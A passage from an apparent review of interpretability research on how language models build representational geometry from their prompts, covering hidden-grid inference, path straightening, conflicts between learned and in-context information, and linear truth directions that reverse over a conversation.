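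After about 2,000 tokens, the model gave higher scores to words from neighbouring positions than to other words. The researchers then left some word-to-word transitions out of the prompt. For instance, "rain" might never come before "dog" even though their positions were neighbours. The model still gave the correct neighbours higher scores for these missing transitions, and the gap was 2.2 standard deviations larger than after a short prompt.

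This rules out simple copying of word pairs, but a model could still copy transitions between categories without a map of the grid. Each link between two positions allows 16 pairs of words in each direction, so the prompt could still contain "snow" followed by "dog" or "rain" followed by "cat". The model could combine these examples with what it learned in training about which words are similar. A stricter test would leave out every transition between two neighbouring positions.

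A simpler experiment with 36 words on a visible 6 by 6 grid has a similar problem. Showing the test sequence once near the start of the prompt hardly changed the model's preference for neighbours, and Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does not rely only on copying. But a walk of 1,000 steps crosses each link about eight times in each direction, so one more example should make little difference even if the model only copies.

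*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) offers some separate evidence that geometry and inference are correlated. Probes identified a hidden context slightly more accurately in sessions where the model inferred it than in those where it did not (0.794 against 0.755). The difference is small and does not show whether the geometry caused the inference or the inference caused the geometry.

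### Straighter paths, but only in some tasks

Hosseini and colleagues mainly measured the curvature of the path that a model's representations follow from one token to the next. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three successive representations, the curvature at x₂ is the angle between the steps x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. An angle of zero means the path is straight at that point. The straightening at a given layer is the average curvature at the first layer minus the average at that layer. A straighter path might make prediction easier, because the next representation would lie roughly in the current direction.

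Longer prompts made the paths straighter in the middle layers for both the visible and the hidden grid, including on transitions left out of the prompt. On the visible grid, the average straightening correlated with the scores of the correct neighbours at 0.99, though over only five prompt lengths.

Straightening is probably separate from the map that Park and colleagues found. A random walk on the grid often turns a corner or doubles back, so its path on a literal map of the grid would be far from straight. The straighter paths must then come from other parts of the representation, and a theory that predicts the map would still have to explain them.

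In few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives several questions with answers before asking a new one, the path did not straighten over the answers. In a task with countries and their capitals, it did straighten over the repeated formatting between each question and answer. With riddles, the path over the answers became more curved as the prompt included more examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model has several ways of learning from its prompt and that no single change in geometry accompanies all of them. They tested only Gemma 2 models and did not test whether altering the paths would change predictions.

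### Learned information against new information

A prompt can also conflict with what a model has learned. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts in small transformers that classified images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images followed by one to classify. In one test, none of the labelled images showed the character to be classified, so the model had to remember its label from training. In another, the prompt gave the characters new labels, and the model had to follow those.

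Transformers that were good at remembering labels grouped images by character, whatever the prompt. Those that were good at following the prompt separated images of the same character according to the character's new label. Few models did both well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of information compete for space in the same representation. They built CoQE, a model that processes the examples and the new image separately and combines the results with an inner product. It did well on both tests, though only on artificial tasks whose answer is a single value.

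Yan and colleagues, by contrast, found that an ordinary transformer can keep known and new tasks in nearly perpendicular directions. The training data may explain the difference. The characters always had the same labels during training, so memorising the labels was enough to answer correctly. The rare dice often appeared too seldom to memorise, so learning from context improved the model's predictions. Llama-3.1-8B also kept the ordinary week and a shuffled week in different principal components, so a pretrained model does not always need separate pathways.

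### Directions that change meaning

Many methods for reading or controlling a language model assume that a direction keeps its meaning in new contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this assumption, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They asked the model yes-or-no questions, recorded its representation of each possible answer, and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones.

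The classifier worked well on new questions without prior context. After the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples of reversed answers, the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way.

These directions might only encode the answer the model was expected to give. To find a more reliable direction, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the classifier with opposite-day prompts among its examples. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI model discussed its own consciousness. The classifier still separated true and false answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but it swapped them on questions about the conversation's topic. The same thing happened with a conversation in which the model claimed spiritual powers.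 A story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

The experiments do not settle whether the model represents different statements as true while it plays a role, or whether the direction encodes something closer to what fits the current conversation. The researchers mention an earlier explanation that a truth direction forms because statements tend to occur near others with the same truth value. If so, a conversation full of false claims might make further false claims on the same topic the expected continuation. This would fit the reversal, but it has not been tested.

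Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the same problem for sparse autoencoder features. One feature related to refusing requests appeared in chat data but did not generalise to ordinary web text. To explain how this can happen, they imagine a dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could encode either "doctor" or "male", and only an input unlike the training data, such as a female doctor, would show which.

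### From corpus averages to a particular prompt

No published theory appears to use only the statistics of the pretraining data to predict the geometry that forms from a prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) is probably the closest attempt. It replaces each head's context-dependent attention weights with the average weight for each ordered pair of tokens in a large corpus, then uses these averages to calculate how each token's mean representation changes from layer to layer.

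The method needs only the model's weights, its initial token vectors and the averages. It reproduced the path of mean representations in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and did so better than a version based on co-occurrence. However, the average attention was strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which may help explain why theories based on co-occurrence work as well as they do in language models.

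Averages no longer fully describe attention heads once a model starts learning from context. Early in training, every attention head in three Pythia models (the largest with 12 billion parameters) could be replaced with its average without increasing the loss on real text. The replacement began to increase the loss at about the time when induction heads usually form, and the gap then widened. In few-shot tasks, the difference between a head's actual output and its average also contained information about the task, and adding these differences to another prompt could make the model perform the task there.

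For a random grid, the corpus averages would give the same geometry however the words are placed, as co-occurrence does. Adler and colleagues can also average attention within a single prompt to get the expected geometry for that prompt. But this requires measuring the model's attention on the prompt, so it describes the new geometry but doesn't predict it from the training data.

A general theory would have to start from the training data, the architecture and the prompt, and predict at least these measurements:

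| What to predict | Results to reproduce |
|---|---|
| How much context the geometry needs | Hundreds of tokens for a grid of 16 words; 5,000 to 10,000 before predictions level off for hidden Markov processes |
| Its shape and the strength of each component | Slow modes of the grid in Llama-3.1-8B; belief states in six open-weight models |
| How far it overlaps with trained geometry | High overlap with common task vectors when rare tasks are few, and chance level when they are many |
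| Which layers contain it | Middle layers for task vectors; late layers for the clearest grids |
| What the model can infer from it | Missing word transitions on a hidden grid, but poor accuracy with hidden rules |
| Which learned directions change meaning | Reversal for questions on a conversation's topic, but not for general questions |
| Where it does not form | No single task vector for hidden brackets; no straightening over few-shot answers |

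Small transformers are the natural place to start because researchers can control all the training data. For the dice, a theory could use the number of rare dice and the amount of data for each to predict when a model will start to extrapolate. It should also predict how many directions the model will use for new dice and how far apart the representations of two particular dice will be. Researchers could then train the model and check all three predictions without fitting a probe first.
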